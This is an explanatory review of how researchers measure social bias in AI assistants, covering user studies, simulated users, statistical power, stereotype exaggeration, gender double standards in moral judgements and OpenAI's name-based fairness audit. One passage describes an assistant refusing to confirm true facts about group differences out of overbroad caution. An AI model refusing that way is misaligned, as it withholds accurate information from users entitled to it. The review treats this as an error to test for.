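Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked participants directly about their identities. In late 2023 they surveyed 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, about their backgrounds and values. They then asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider and continued with the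 best one. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to a detailed profile of the participant.

Groups may rate an assistant differently because they ask about different topics. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tested many links between identity and topic, and 11% were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Suppose an assistant's answers about travel deserve 80 out of 100 and its answers about abortion deserve 50, whoever asks. A group that asks about travel 80% of the time and abortion 20% of the time will give an average rating of 74, and a group that divides its questions equally between the two will give 65. The second group gets worse answers on average, but the assistant isn't treating its members differently from anyone else who asks the same thing.

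Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who asked nearly the same question. PRISM includes some groups like this, such as seven religious and seven nonreligious people who asked whether God exists. But matching people this way leaves few to compare. PRISM also differs from everyday use because the models had instructions to answer in 50 words or fewer.

### Surveys after a real chat

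In a simple user study, people talk to an assistant and then report how satisfied they were, what they learned and whether they would use it again. Researchers have used this design to compare how different groups experienced GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Tests before and after the chat measure learning better than ratings do, because people can enjoy an answer without learning from it.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) studied the preferences of 23,404 people in Britain and the United States across 28 models. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Participants sent each message to two unnamed models at once and, after at least three messages, said which model was better. Preferences varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups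 and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

These rankings show that people want different things from an assistant, but not whether an assistant serves some groups worse than others. If every model gave Black users worse answers by the same amount, the order of the models would stay the same. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons of trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when judging the overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy in most chats, or a short conversation on a topic the user chose may not reveal enough to judge.

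### Experiments that vary the bias

To test how an assistant's bias affects users, researchers can randomly assign people to one of two versions and then ask everyone to choose between job applicants. One version has hidden instructions to show a bias, such as favouring men for technical jobs. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything else, including their existing prejudices. A third group with no assistant helps researchers tell whether the assistant strengthened a bias or merely failed to correct it. Vlasceanu and Amodio's image-search experiments couldn't make that distinction.

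Participants can steer a chat, unlike a fixed page of pictures, so two people with the same biased assistant may see very different amounts of bias. The safe comparison includes everyone in both groups, whatever they saw, even though this makes the measured effect smaller. Those who saw a stereotyped answer may have seen it because of what they asked, so if researchers analysed only them, they would no longer match the people in the other group.

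The researcher also decides how strong the bias is. An experimental assistant might slant every answer, while a real one slants one in a thousand. The experiment then shows what such bias can do, but researchers need an audit to estimate how often it occurs in real assistants.

### Interviews, diaries and audits by users

In an interview study, researchers ask people about their experiences with an assistant, often with the chat history open. In a diary study, participants write down what happened soon after each use, for days or weeks, so they have less time to forget. Either method could reveal something that no audit was looking for, such as a user who has stopped mentioning their religion because the answers changed when they did. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from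 the way people interact with personalised tools. But a few dozen accounts can't establish how common a problem is, and a user who suspects unfair treatment has only their own answers as evidence. Researchers can test that suspicion with a counterfactual audit.

Users can also run audits themselves. According to *WeAudit* (2025), ordinary users often find harmful biases in image generators that expert auditors miss, but companies struggle to guide users' searches and to turn their reports into improvements. When each user sees only one answer, users can partly overcome that limit by pooling the answers they receive.

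Users' reports of bias depend on what they find objectionable. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 play invented characters of different races, genders and political views, 20 per group, and choose between two actions in everyday situations. They collected 506 situations in which the groups chose differently. Then 500 Americans compared pairs drawn from 306 of these and picked the situation in each pair that more urgently deserved review. In one situation, the female characters were more likely than the male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, and another found it realistic. An audit by users may therefore miss the most widely shared stereotypes.

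### Can simulated users replace real ones?

User studies are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model play the user. Several studies have compared these simulated users with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a program checks whether the AI agent made the right changes to an order or booking.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers served by a GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for White Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English, a gap that remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real participants by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the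 first group and 20.3 for the second. A test with simulated customers alone would have missed the gap because the same simulation represented both groups. The results of simulated tests also depended on which model played the customer. In a separate run of all the shopping tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, an increase of 8.9 points, compared with the 11.2-point gap between the two groups of Americans.

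Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than people, gave all their details at the start and seldom complained about mistakes. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. An assistant that fails people who are vague or annoyed could therefore still pass a simulated test.

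Two studies give more support to simulation. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents, and gave the simulators profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles. The best simulators' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants on simulated users, then tested them with people. Testing the assistants on simulators they hadn't trained with reproduced the drop in performance seen with people, so using several simulators gives some protection against overestimating an assistant's performance.

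Those results concern which assistant is better overall. Comparing groups requires a simulator that is about equally accurate for each of them, and Seshadri and colleagues found that theirs wasn't. Telling the simulator to play an elderly or a Black user may make the comparison less reliable, because the simulator can produce a stereotype. In Alexander and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.4's very conservative characters tended to avoid digital options, for example by completing the census offline. Simulated users can help researchers find faults and choose what to test, but they can't currently show that an assistant serves real groups equally.

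### How many people does a study need?

Researchers usually express a gap between groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread. If satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap of 0.2 is 4 points. A study comparing two equal groups needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² people in each group, where d is the gap in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a gap of 0.2, that is about 392 people per group. Halving the gap to 0.1 quadruples the number to about 1,570.

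A study needs more people when one of the groups it compares is a small minority. If that group is a tenth of the sample, the study needs about 2,180 people, including 218 from the minority. Two equal groups would need only 784 people in total, so recruiting extra people from the minority reduces the sample required. Testing whether a biased assistant affects women more than men takes an even larger sample, because the study has to compare two uncertain effects. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between them takes about 3,140 people in four equal groups.

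Small studies can therefore miss unequal service. Seshadri and colleagues found no significant differences between countries, but only about 40 people per country did four tasks each, or about 160 attempts per country. The agent succeeded 49.2% of the time with young American speakers of Standard English and 43.5% of the time with young Kenyans. Detecting a true gap of that size would take about 1,200 attempts per group.

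Most user studies are too small to show whether a rare fault affects one group more than another. Eloundou and colleagues' judge found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers to ordinary requests. A fault that occurs in 0.1% of answers would appear about eight times in 8,000 exchanges divided equally between two groups. With eight cases, the difference would be statistically significant only if all eight occurred in the same group. Even if the fault were three times as common in one group as in the other, that would happen only about 10% of the time. Detecting a rate twice as high in one group as in the other, with the same 0.1% average overall, takes about 35,000 exchanges per group, which is feasible in an automated audit.

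Several exchanges with one person also provide less information than the same number with different people, since one person's experiences tend to be similar. If ten people each contributed 800 of the 8,000 exchanges, researchers would learn very little about anyone else.

In large audits, almost any difference is statistically significant. Eloundou and colleagues note that with their sample size, even differences of less than one percentage point could be significant. Whether such a difference matters depends on its size and what it consists of.

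### Other threats to validity

A study that tests many groups, topics and measures is likely to find a difference by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but detecting a gap of 0.2 then takes about 747 people per group instead of 392.

Alexander and colleagues tested 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender or politics. If a scenario showed no difference, they could rewrite it up to three times, and they didn't correct for these repeated attempts. Even if GPT-5.4 had no bias, four attempts at the 5% significance level would produce a false alarm in up to 19% of combinations, or about 150. They found differences in 506, so most are probably real, but nobody can be sure of any particular one without repeating the test.

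Most of these user studies recruited people through Prolific, where members take part in research for pay. In Alexander and colleagues' sample, 55% had at least a bachelor's degree, and liberals outnumbered conservatives almost two to one. Kirk and colleagues say their participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison within such a sample, but the effect may differ among people who rarely use a computer, who may also be the people an assistant serves worst.

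Developers can also change a model during a study. In WildChat, the share of toxic answers fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update by OpenAI. A researcher who had recruited women in May and men in July could have mistaken the update's effect for a difference between the sexes. Researchers can prevent this by recruiting all groups at the same time or by using a fixed version of the model, though the public may be using a newer version by the time the results appear.

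Participants may also guess what a study is about and behave accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who notices that an assistant keeps recommending men may choose a woman to avoid looking prejudiced. Researchers can hide the purpose among unrelated tasks and ask at the end what participants thought it was, but people can't fully consent to seeing biased material if they don't know it is biased. Researchers usually explain everything afterwards, though this may not undo the effect. In Guilbeault and colleagues' image-search experiment, one measure of bias still differed from the control group's three days later. Researchers therefore have reason to use the mildest bias that could answer their question and to check participants' beliefs again after the explanation. But a milder bias usually has a smaller effect, so more people have to see it for the study to detect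 that effect.

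## Do assistants repeat stereotypes about social groups, and do they exaggerate them?

Language models repeat many stereotypes, but whether they exaggerate them depends on what they are compared with. ChatGPT wrote résumés in which women were younger than men, although US census figures show no such gap among workers. Models playing members of minorities also used more clichés than real people did. But when models and people completed the same stories about illness, the models showed less stigma.

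### Women's ages in pictures, text and résumés

Age is useful for testing whether a stereotype is accurate, because official statistics record it. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. US census figures since 2009 show no clear difference between the ages of working women and working men.

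People or software had to judge age from a face for many of the pictures, and make-up or photo filters could mislead them. Pictures of celebrities avoid this problem because celebrities' real ages are public. Among them, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. But celebrities are an unusual group, and these gaps may reflect who gets film roles.

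To check ordinary jobs, the researchers matched 867 of their Google searches to census occupations. The census doesn't break down each occupation by both age and sex, so they compared whole industries. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but in Google's pictures the men were older. The paper emphasises that men looked older especially in jobs with high status and pay, but this tendency is weak. The correlations are about 0.1, so they account for only about 1% of the variation.

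Text on the internet has a similar slant. Roles that GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, associates with men, such as chairman of the board, also tend to be associated with older age. The correlation across 3,495 social categories was 0.87, and eight other language models gave similar results. These scores measure associations between words and have no unit, so they can't show how many years younger than men a model represents women as being.

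Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment that 459 Americans completed. As in the experiment they published in 2024, one group uploaded pictures of 22 occupations from Google Images and a control group searched for unrelated things. Both groups estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Estimates were 5.5 years lower after uploading a picture of a woman than after uploading a picture of a man for the same occupation. The comparisons with the control group suggest a smaller gap, since estimates were 1.75 years lower than the control group's after pictures of women and 0.64 years higher after pictures of men.

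Participants again chose their own pictures, so those who already thought of an occupation as young and female could pick one to match. Even in the control group, people who thought an occupation was mostly female guessed that its members were 2.15 years younger. The gap was 0.84 years wider in the picture group, and this difference is a more cautious estimate of what the search added. The experiment tested an image search engine, so it can't show how a chat assistant would affect the same beliefs.

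In mid-2024, the researchers separately tested ChatGPT using GPT-4o mini, a small model. It wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half for applicants with female names and half for those with male names. The women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. Applicants in résumés written without a name fell in between. When the model chose the applicant's name and sex itself, the men were again older, by 1.3 years. The census shows no age gap between women and men, so ChatGPT exaggerated the difference. The census comparison covers only age, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT also exaggerated the gap in experience.

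GPT-4o mini then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. Young women scored higher than young men, but older men scored highest. After adjusting for occupation and name, each extra year of age added only about 0.04 points, so being 1.6 years younger would lower an applicant's score by less than a tenth of a point. Differences this small would rarely matter if a recruiter read every résumé, but they could if the recruiter read only the top ten out of several hundred with nearly identical scores.

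Docking et al. (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 short descriptions of patients with 18 medical conditions. For all 18, the patients' racial mix differed from US epidemiological estimates. The paper illustrates its measure with a model whose HIV patients are 60% Black, compared with 40% in representative studies, an overrepresentation of 20 percentage points. Medical students who learned from such cases could misjudge how common a disease is in different racial groups.

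### Stigma about illness

A 2026 study in *Nature Health* by Xi Wang of Peking University and colleagues found that models can be heavily biased about illness and still be less biased than people. According to Safety News' *AI Chatbots play growing role from hiring to health care*, the researchers first asked models including Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek to judge claims about illness, such as that people become mentally ill because they lack self-discipline. The models' answers generally showed less stigma than those of thousands of people in earlier surveys.

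The researchers then had the models complete 51 short stories, in English and Chinese. In one, Nick seems ideal for a vacant room in a shared apartment and mentions something about his health. The model writes what the current roommates do after discussing it privately. In other stories, a qualified colleague might join a project or a student with excellent grades might win an award.

Across the stories, the models were 13 to 17 times more likely to write a negative ending for a character with a health condition than for a healthy one. The 399 people who completed the same stories were up to 23 times more likely to do so. The models therefore treated the two groups very unequally, though less so than people did.

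Ratios like these don't show how common the negative endings were. An increase from 1% to 15% and one from 5% to 75% are both fifteenfold, but the second would affect far more characters. A negative ending also isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice, because a writer who thinks Nick deserves the room may still expect, perhaps correctly, that the roommates will turn him down. Whether people or models write the stories, the endings measure predicted rejection, not approval of it. Even an accurate prediction could do harm, for example if it led an assistant to discourage someone with HIV from applying for a room.

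How much an assistant stereotypes a group can depend on the language of the request. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3 standard questionnaires about the stigma of mental illness. Both models generally showed more stigma in Chinese than in English. A developer who tested only in English would underestimate the stigma that Chinese-speaking users encounter.

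### Warmth, competence and caricature

Psychologists often describe stereotypes in terms of warmth (how friendly and well-meaning a group seems) and competence (how capable it seems). *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) used these two dimensions to compare models' survey answers about these minorities with those of human participants. The answers were similar, so by that baseline the models reproduced the stereotypes.

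Wölfle and Schmuck (2026) studied how ChatGPT models portray the warmth and competence of women and men in ratings, stories and images, and found that the models exaggerated stereotypes. According to Lee, in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, the stereotyped differences between the sexes were larger in ChatGPT's output than in content made by people. Lee doesn't say how much larger, and a slight excess would be much less worrying than a doubling.

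Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found that AI image generators showed fewer women than men for "competent person", but more women for "warm person" and for plain "person". Ulloa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google's image search, where "person" gave balanced results and "intelligent person" gave mostly men. A check that used only the neutral word would have missed the stereotype in both studies. The women in the generated pictures also had broader smiles and tilted their heads more, and their faces took up less of the frame. These biases varied considerably between image generators. The study measures bias against a baseline of equal treatment of women and men, so it can't show whether a human illustrator would have done better.

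Models can also exaggerate by giving one person many stereotypical traits at once. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a comparison of 141 real people with more than 1,500 invented ones. The researchers told models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek v2.5 to play people of a certain age, gender, race, occupation and nationality, and to describe themselves in character. When a model played a 50-year-old African American woman, its description mentioned gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. The real participants described more individual things, such as their work, parenting, volunteering and health.

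Any one of those topics might come up in a real woman's answer. If each were important to 30% of such women, independently of the others, fewer than 1% would care about all four. Real interests tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher, but a description can still be implausible as a whole when each detail is plausible. Much of this language is also flattering, so a filter that looks for insults won't catch it.

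The comparison is a little unfair, because real people could draw on their whole lives while the models had only a short list of traits. The result therefore applies more to invented characters and simulated users than to ordinary answers about Black women. In a study with simulated users, this effect would make members of a group look more alike than they are.

### Direct questions and hidden associations

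In the illness study, the models did well on direct questions and much worse on stories. Developers train models to avoid overt stereotypes, and a direct question about prejudice resembles the cases this training covers. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of medical decisions, raises the concern that subtler biases can survive this training.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a method from psychology to test models for stereotypes. Models that gave unprejudiced answers to direct questions still linked social groups with stereotypes when they had to pair words. For example, a researcher might ask a model to write either "Anna" or "Peter" next to each of the words "kitchen", "salary", "wedding" and "office". If the model keeps writing "Anna" next to "kitchen" and "wedding", it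 has associated women with home and family, even if it would reject the claim that women belong at home.

Critics object that association tests may not predict what an assistant does in use. The pairing task doesn't allow the most sensible answer, which is that any of the words could go with either name. A model must also have learned a stereotype to recognise it in a user's question or explain why it is wrong, so an association alone isn't a fault. Lum and colleagues used other tests, but their results support the objection. The models that showed the least bias on short tests of gender and occupation usually didn't write the least biased stories. Association tests can suggest which stereotypes to look for, but researchers need to test assistants with realistic requests to find out whether users see them.

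### When avoiding stereotypes creates other errors

Assistants that often avoid giving characters a gender can still favor males when they do give one. Researchers at the University of Washington (2026) asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, for stories about talking animals, without specifying the animals' sex. In 23,800 responses, 57% of the characters were gender-neutral or had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female, so about one in twenty of the characters with a gender was female. According to ScienceAlert, people who wrote stories from the same prompts included more female characters than the models did.

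The study's senior author, Walsh, suspects that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias and have "basically erased female animal characters" in the process. The researchers couldn't confirm this because most of the models are proprietary. Counting only the male characters might have hidden the bias, because they made up less than half of the total.

An assistant can also avoid stereotypes so broadly that it refuses to state facts about inequality. For example, a student writing an essay about discrimination might ask whether men hold most chief executive jobs in the United States. They do, but the assistant might reply that it can't generalise about gender. A test made up only of false stereotypes would give this assistant full marks for rejecting everything. A better test would also include true statements about differences between groups and count refusals to confirm them as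 errors.

Telling a fact about a group from a stereotype requires attention to wording. "Most chief executives are men" describes who has the job, while "men make better chief executives" is a claim about ability that the employment figures don't support. An assistant that treats the two sentences alike will either withhold the first, which is true, or endorse the second, which is a prejudice.

### Harsher judgements of men

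Some of the most consistent recent findings concern bias against men. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on GAMA-Bench, which contains 1,298 situations in which the user describes their own bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. In one, a user who keeps bees with a partner spends the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else and tells the partner to trust their vision. Each situation has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". The researchers used other models to check the situations for hints of gender before adding these words.

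Gemini 3 Pro then scored the answers on six measures, including punitive words, empathy and whether the answer put all the blame on the user. In conflicts between partners, the ten models put all the blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. Answers to women contained more therapeutic language and devoted a larger share of the text to empathy. The differences were smaller in public conflicts, such as disputes over taking credit for a colleague's work, where the gap in full blame was about 6 points.

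| How often the answer put all the blame on the user | Man, conflict with partner | Woman, conflict with partner | Man, public conflict | Woman, public conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |

The situations with partners change both the user's sex and the partner's, because the man has wronged a girlfriend and the woman has wronged a boyfriend. The responses may be harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. Only the user's sex changes in the public conflicts, so they isolate its effect better. For GPT-5.4, the gap falls from 22 points with partners to less than 3 in public conflicts. But the public conflicts also differ in subject, and insecurity and repairing a relationship are less relevant to a quarrel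 over credit at work.

Physical danger can't be the main explanation for the harsher answers, because the gap in full blame was larger for invading a partner's privacy (26 points) than for minor violence (19 points). Men's violence against their partners tends to be more dangerous, which could justify some difference in advice about physical coercion.

The scoring seems reliable enough to establish the direction of the bias. When Si and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the gaps had the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the user's sex agreed with the automated judge about 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure. The benchmark compares how models treat men and women but doesn't compare models with people, so it can't show whether the models exaggerate a human double standard or only reproduce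 it. Because the person being judged is the user, the result also bears on whether assistants treat users differently based on who they are.

Earlier models showed a similar bias when they judged characters in stories. In *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo sometimes gave different verdicts on male and female characters, and 85% of those differences favoured the woman. However, its verdicts differed by gender less often than those of the other models.

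The gender and pronouns used in a sentence can also change how models judge it. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) had models from six families judge whether 550 sentences were fair, each written in 27 versions that differed only in gender and pronouns. The best-performing model was 19.6% more likely to judge sentences about a single non-binary person "fair", and 22.9% more likely to judge sentences that addressed a group of men "unfair". These were the largest effects in each direction.

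### From laboratory prompts to real conversations

Nearly all of these results come from requests that researchers designed, and real users may seldom ask anything similar. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, compared laboratory results with real conversations. They first had ten Chinese models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are" and "They are". People tend to favour their own group, and the researchers tested whether models write more warmly about "us" than about "them".

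Most of the models did, but the effect was often small in post-trained models. Many of the odds ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2, where 1 means no difference. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the chance of a positive sentence from 50% to about 55%. Models with only pre-training were more hostile towards "them". Written Mandarin has a separate word for "they" for an all-female group, and several models produced more toxic sentences after that word than after the ordinary one.

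The researchers then searched the Chinese conversations in WildChat, Zhao and colleagues' collection of chats, and extracted 4,079 sentences about "us" or "them". Users' sentences showed no clear bias, but the assistants' sentences did, with odds ratios about twice as high. On the face of it, the assistants were adding the bias themselves.

In English, by contrast, users were at least as biased as the assistants. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) also used WildChat. For the assistants, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.71 times as high for "We are" as for "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 1.40 times as high for "They are" as for "We are". The corresponding figures for users were 2.17 and 2.20.

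The Chinese result is the weaker of the two because only 493 of its sentences came from users, and a small sample can easily miss a real bias. It also doesn't cover the ten Chinese models tested in the laboratory, since all the WildChat conversations were with versions of ChatGPT. Of the sentences, 85.5% came from conversations with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Only 65 sentences used the female form of "they", too few to check the finding about women. Liu and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

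Both studies also rely on tone, which is a poor guide to prejudice. An assistant asked to write a company's web page will produce many positive sentences about what "we" do. An appeal for flood victims might say "They are exhausted and have lost their homes", which is negative in tone but sympathetic. The WildChat results show that the difference in tone occurs outside the laboratory, but not that the assistants were unfair to anyone. To test for unfairness, researchers would need to collect real requests about particular groups, have people answer them too, and compare how the assistants and the people portray each group.

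## Do assistants answer differently when they know who is asking?

In OpenAI's tests, giving ChatGPT the user's name rarely made its answers more stereotyped. Other researchers found larger differences when they told a model the user's sex, ethnicity or education outright, especially when they asked for a number such as a salary. These results are compatible because the tests gave the models different information and asked for different things.

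### How an assistant learns who the user is

Users often reveal their identity, for example by pasting in a résumé with a name at the top. Some products ask for it, such as Inflection's chatbot Pi, which requests every user's first name. Eloundou and colleagues report that the user's name was the most common item in ChatGPT's memory. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats.

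ChatGPT users can also write custom instructions, a short profile that goes to the model with every conversation. OpenAI's software puts this profile inside a message stating that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and that the model should acknowledge it only when a request directly concerns it. Eloundou and colleagues found that a name had more effect in memory than in custom instructions. Across their tasks, GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful gender stereotypes was roughly twice as high with memory, although the same tasks tended to have the highest rates with both methods. The warning in the message may explain part of the gap.

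Outside researchers auditing ChatGPT can reproduce custom instructions through OpenAI's programming interface, but they can't reproduce memory exactly. If they follow the paper's directions, they will probably find less bias than people encounter when using ChatGPT with memory switched on.

### Replaying real requests under different names

The requests in OpenAI's study came from paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers and date from late 2023 to 9 January 2024. GPT-4o sorted about 11.4 million of them into nine domains, such as employment and travel, and 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or recommending restaurants. About 30% fitted one of the tasks. The researchers kept up to 20,000 requests per task and set aside 100,000 random ones to represent ordinary use. They then used six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, to generate new answers with different names given for the user.

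Real requests differ from the prompts in tests where a model makes decisions about people. Eloundou and colleagues took 18,900 prompts from one such test, which covers loans, housing and similar decisions, and mixed them with the same number of real chats. A program that grouped the texts by similarity separated the two kinds almost perfectly. A model's record on loan decisions is therefore weak evidence of how it treats people who want help with a cover letter.

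To compare women and men, the researchers used 30 of the most common names in US births since 1960, such as Jennifer and Michael. More than 98% of the babies with each name had the same recorded sex. To compare racial groups, they used 320 names, 40 for women and 40 for men in each of four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. The names for Black women include Lakisha and Ebony, and those for White men include Connor and Garrett.

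Names like these are unusually clear signals of race. Many Black Americans have names that aren't on the list for Black people, and the study can't show how ChatGPT would treat them if it learned their race some other way. Vishal Mirza, who studies bias in AI, objects more broadly that a name is a narrow signal. OpenAI acknowledges that not everyone shares their name with ChatGPT and that other information probably affects answers too.

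### How the stereotype score works

GPT-4o judged the answers in pairs, one generated for a woman's name and one for a man's. In an early version of the test, the researchers told GPT-4o which answer belonged to which group, and it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often still did so when they swapped the groups, although the same difference can hardly be a stereotype in both directions. The researchers fixed this by hiding the groups and asking GPT-4o whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to whom.

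Since answers vary, some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. To account for this, the score is the share of pairs that match a harmful stereotype minus the share that match it in reverse.

For example, the request for five "ece" projects could be about education or engineering. When the user's name was Anthony, 5% of ChatGPT's answers were about education and 95% were about engineering. When it was Ashley, the answers were split about evenly. If we treat that split as exactly half, a random pair of answers, one for each name, has a 47.5% chance (0.50 × 0.95) of giving education to Ashley and engineering to Anthony, and a 2.5% chance (0.50 × 0.05) of the reverse. The score is the difference, 45%.

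The score equals the difference between the two names' rates of education answers, 50% minus 5%. The two always match in a case like this because, if *a* is the share of education answers for Ashley and *b* is the share for Anthony, the score is *a*(1 − *b*) − *b*(1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* − *b*. If both names got education projects half the time, a quarter of pairs would look stereotyped and a quarter would look reversed, so the score would be zero.

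This calculation assumes that the judge labels every such pair harmful. Many, though not necessarily all, of the human raters saw a harmful stereotype here. If the judge labeled only 60% of the pairs in each direction harmful, the score would fall to 27%.

The score can't detect a stereotype that appears equally in everyone's answers. If ChatGPT wrote every engineer as a man for both Ashley and Anthony, the score would be zero because the answers wouldn't depend on the name. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, and Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never responds has no name bias.

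### What changing the name did

GPT-4o rated answers from GPT-4o mini to the 100,000 random requests on nine qualities, including accuracy, clarity and politeness. Average ratings for women's and men's names differed by less than 0.1%, and the largest difference between racial groups was 0.15%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Eloundou and colleagues also cite Morehouse and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 write cover letters for different users and found no significant difference in quality.

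With so many requests, this is good evidence that a name makes little difference to quality on average. But the human checks of GPT-4o's judgement covered stereotypes and writing style, so it is less certain that people would agree with its accuracy ratings. An average over random chats could also hide a problem in a less common task, such as immigration advice, where a mistake may seriously harm the user.

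On random requests, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was under 0.1% of pairs for every model. That rate could come from a tiny bias in many requests or a large bias in very few. For example, if one request in 450 were as biased as the "ece" request and the rest had no bias, the average would be 0.1%.

Reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes in the expected direction. Chance alone would have produced both about equally often, so names do affect ChatGPT's answers, though the effect is small.

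Bias was largest when the user left the model a lot of freedom. Writing a story was the worst task, with a rate above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The paper also lists writing a rap song, creating a business plan and giving career advice among the more biased tasks. Biased stories may do little harm to the person who asked for them, but biased career advice could affect what someone studies or which jobs they apply for, so even a lower rate there might matter more.

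Some differences were too slight to count as stereotypes. GPT-4o rated answers to users with women's names as using more general, everyday language in about 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Answers to users with men's names tended to include more technical terms, and stories written for them had a slightly darker tone. Since GPT-4o can be too sensitive to wording, users might not notice these differences even if they saw both answers.

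Scores for racial stereotypes were generally lower than those for gender stereotypes. Travel was an exception, partly because a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. But GPT-4o's judgments matched people's less closely for race than for gender, especially with Hispanic-sounding names, so the low scores are weaker evidence of fairness.

### The effect of post-training

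Eloundou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made biases 3 to 12 times smaller in models that had already learned from examples to follow instructions. They tested four models on 19 sets of requests, which they chose because the sets showed bias and came from different domains. Stereotypes became less common in all 19 sets.

One request was "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's answer to Melissa described this as a ratio of adults to infants, while its answer to Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model answered both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

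The early answers were wrong as well as stereotyped, so part of the improvement may come from models getting better at working out what the user wants, which reduces guessing based on a name. This would help less with stories, which have no single correct answer, and would fit the finding that stories were the worst task even for finished models. But the study doesn't separate this effect from training aimed directly at bias.

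### What a small rate means at ChatGPT's scale

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so even a rare fault affects many people. Suppose each user makes ten requests a week, ChatGPT has the user's name in 15% of them, and 0.1% of those answers would form a stereotyped pair with the answer given to someone of the other sex. ChatGPT would then give 1.8 million such answers a week. The true figure could be lower, since the measured rates were below 0.1%, or higher, since ChatGPT may now have more users' names than it did in 2024.

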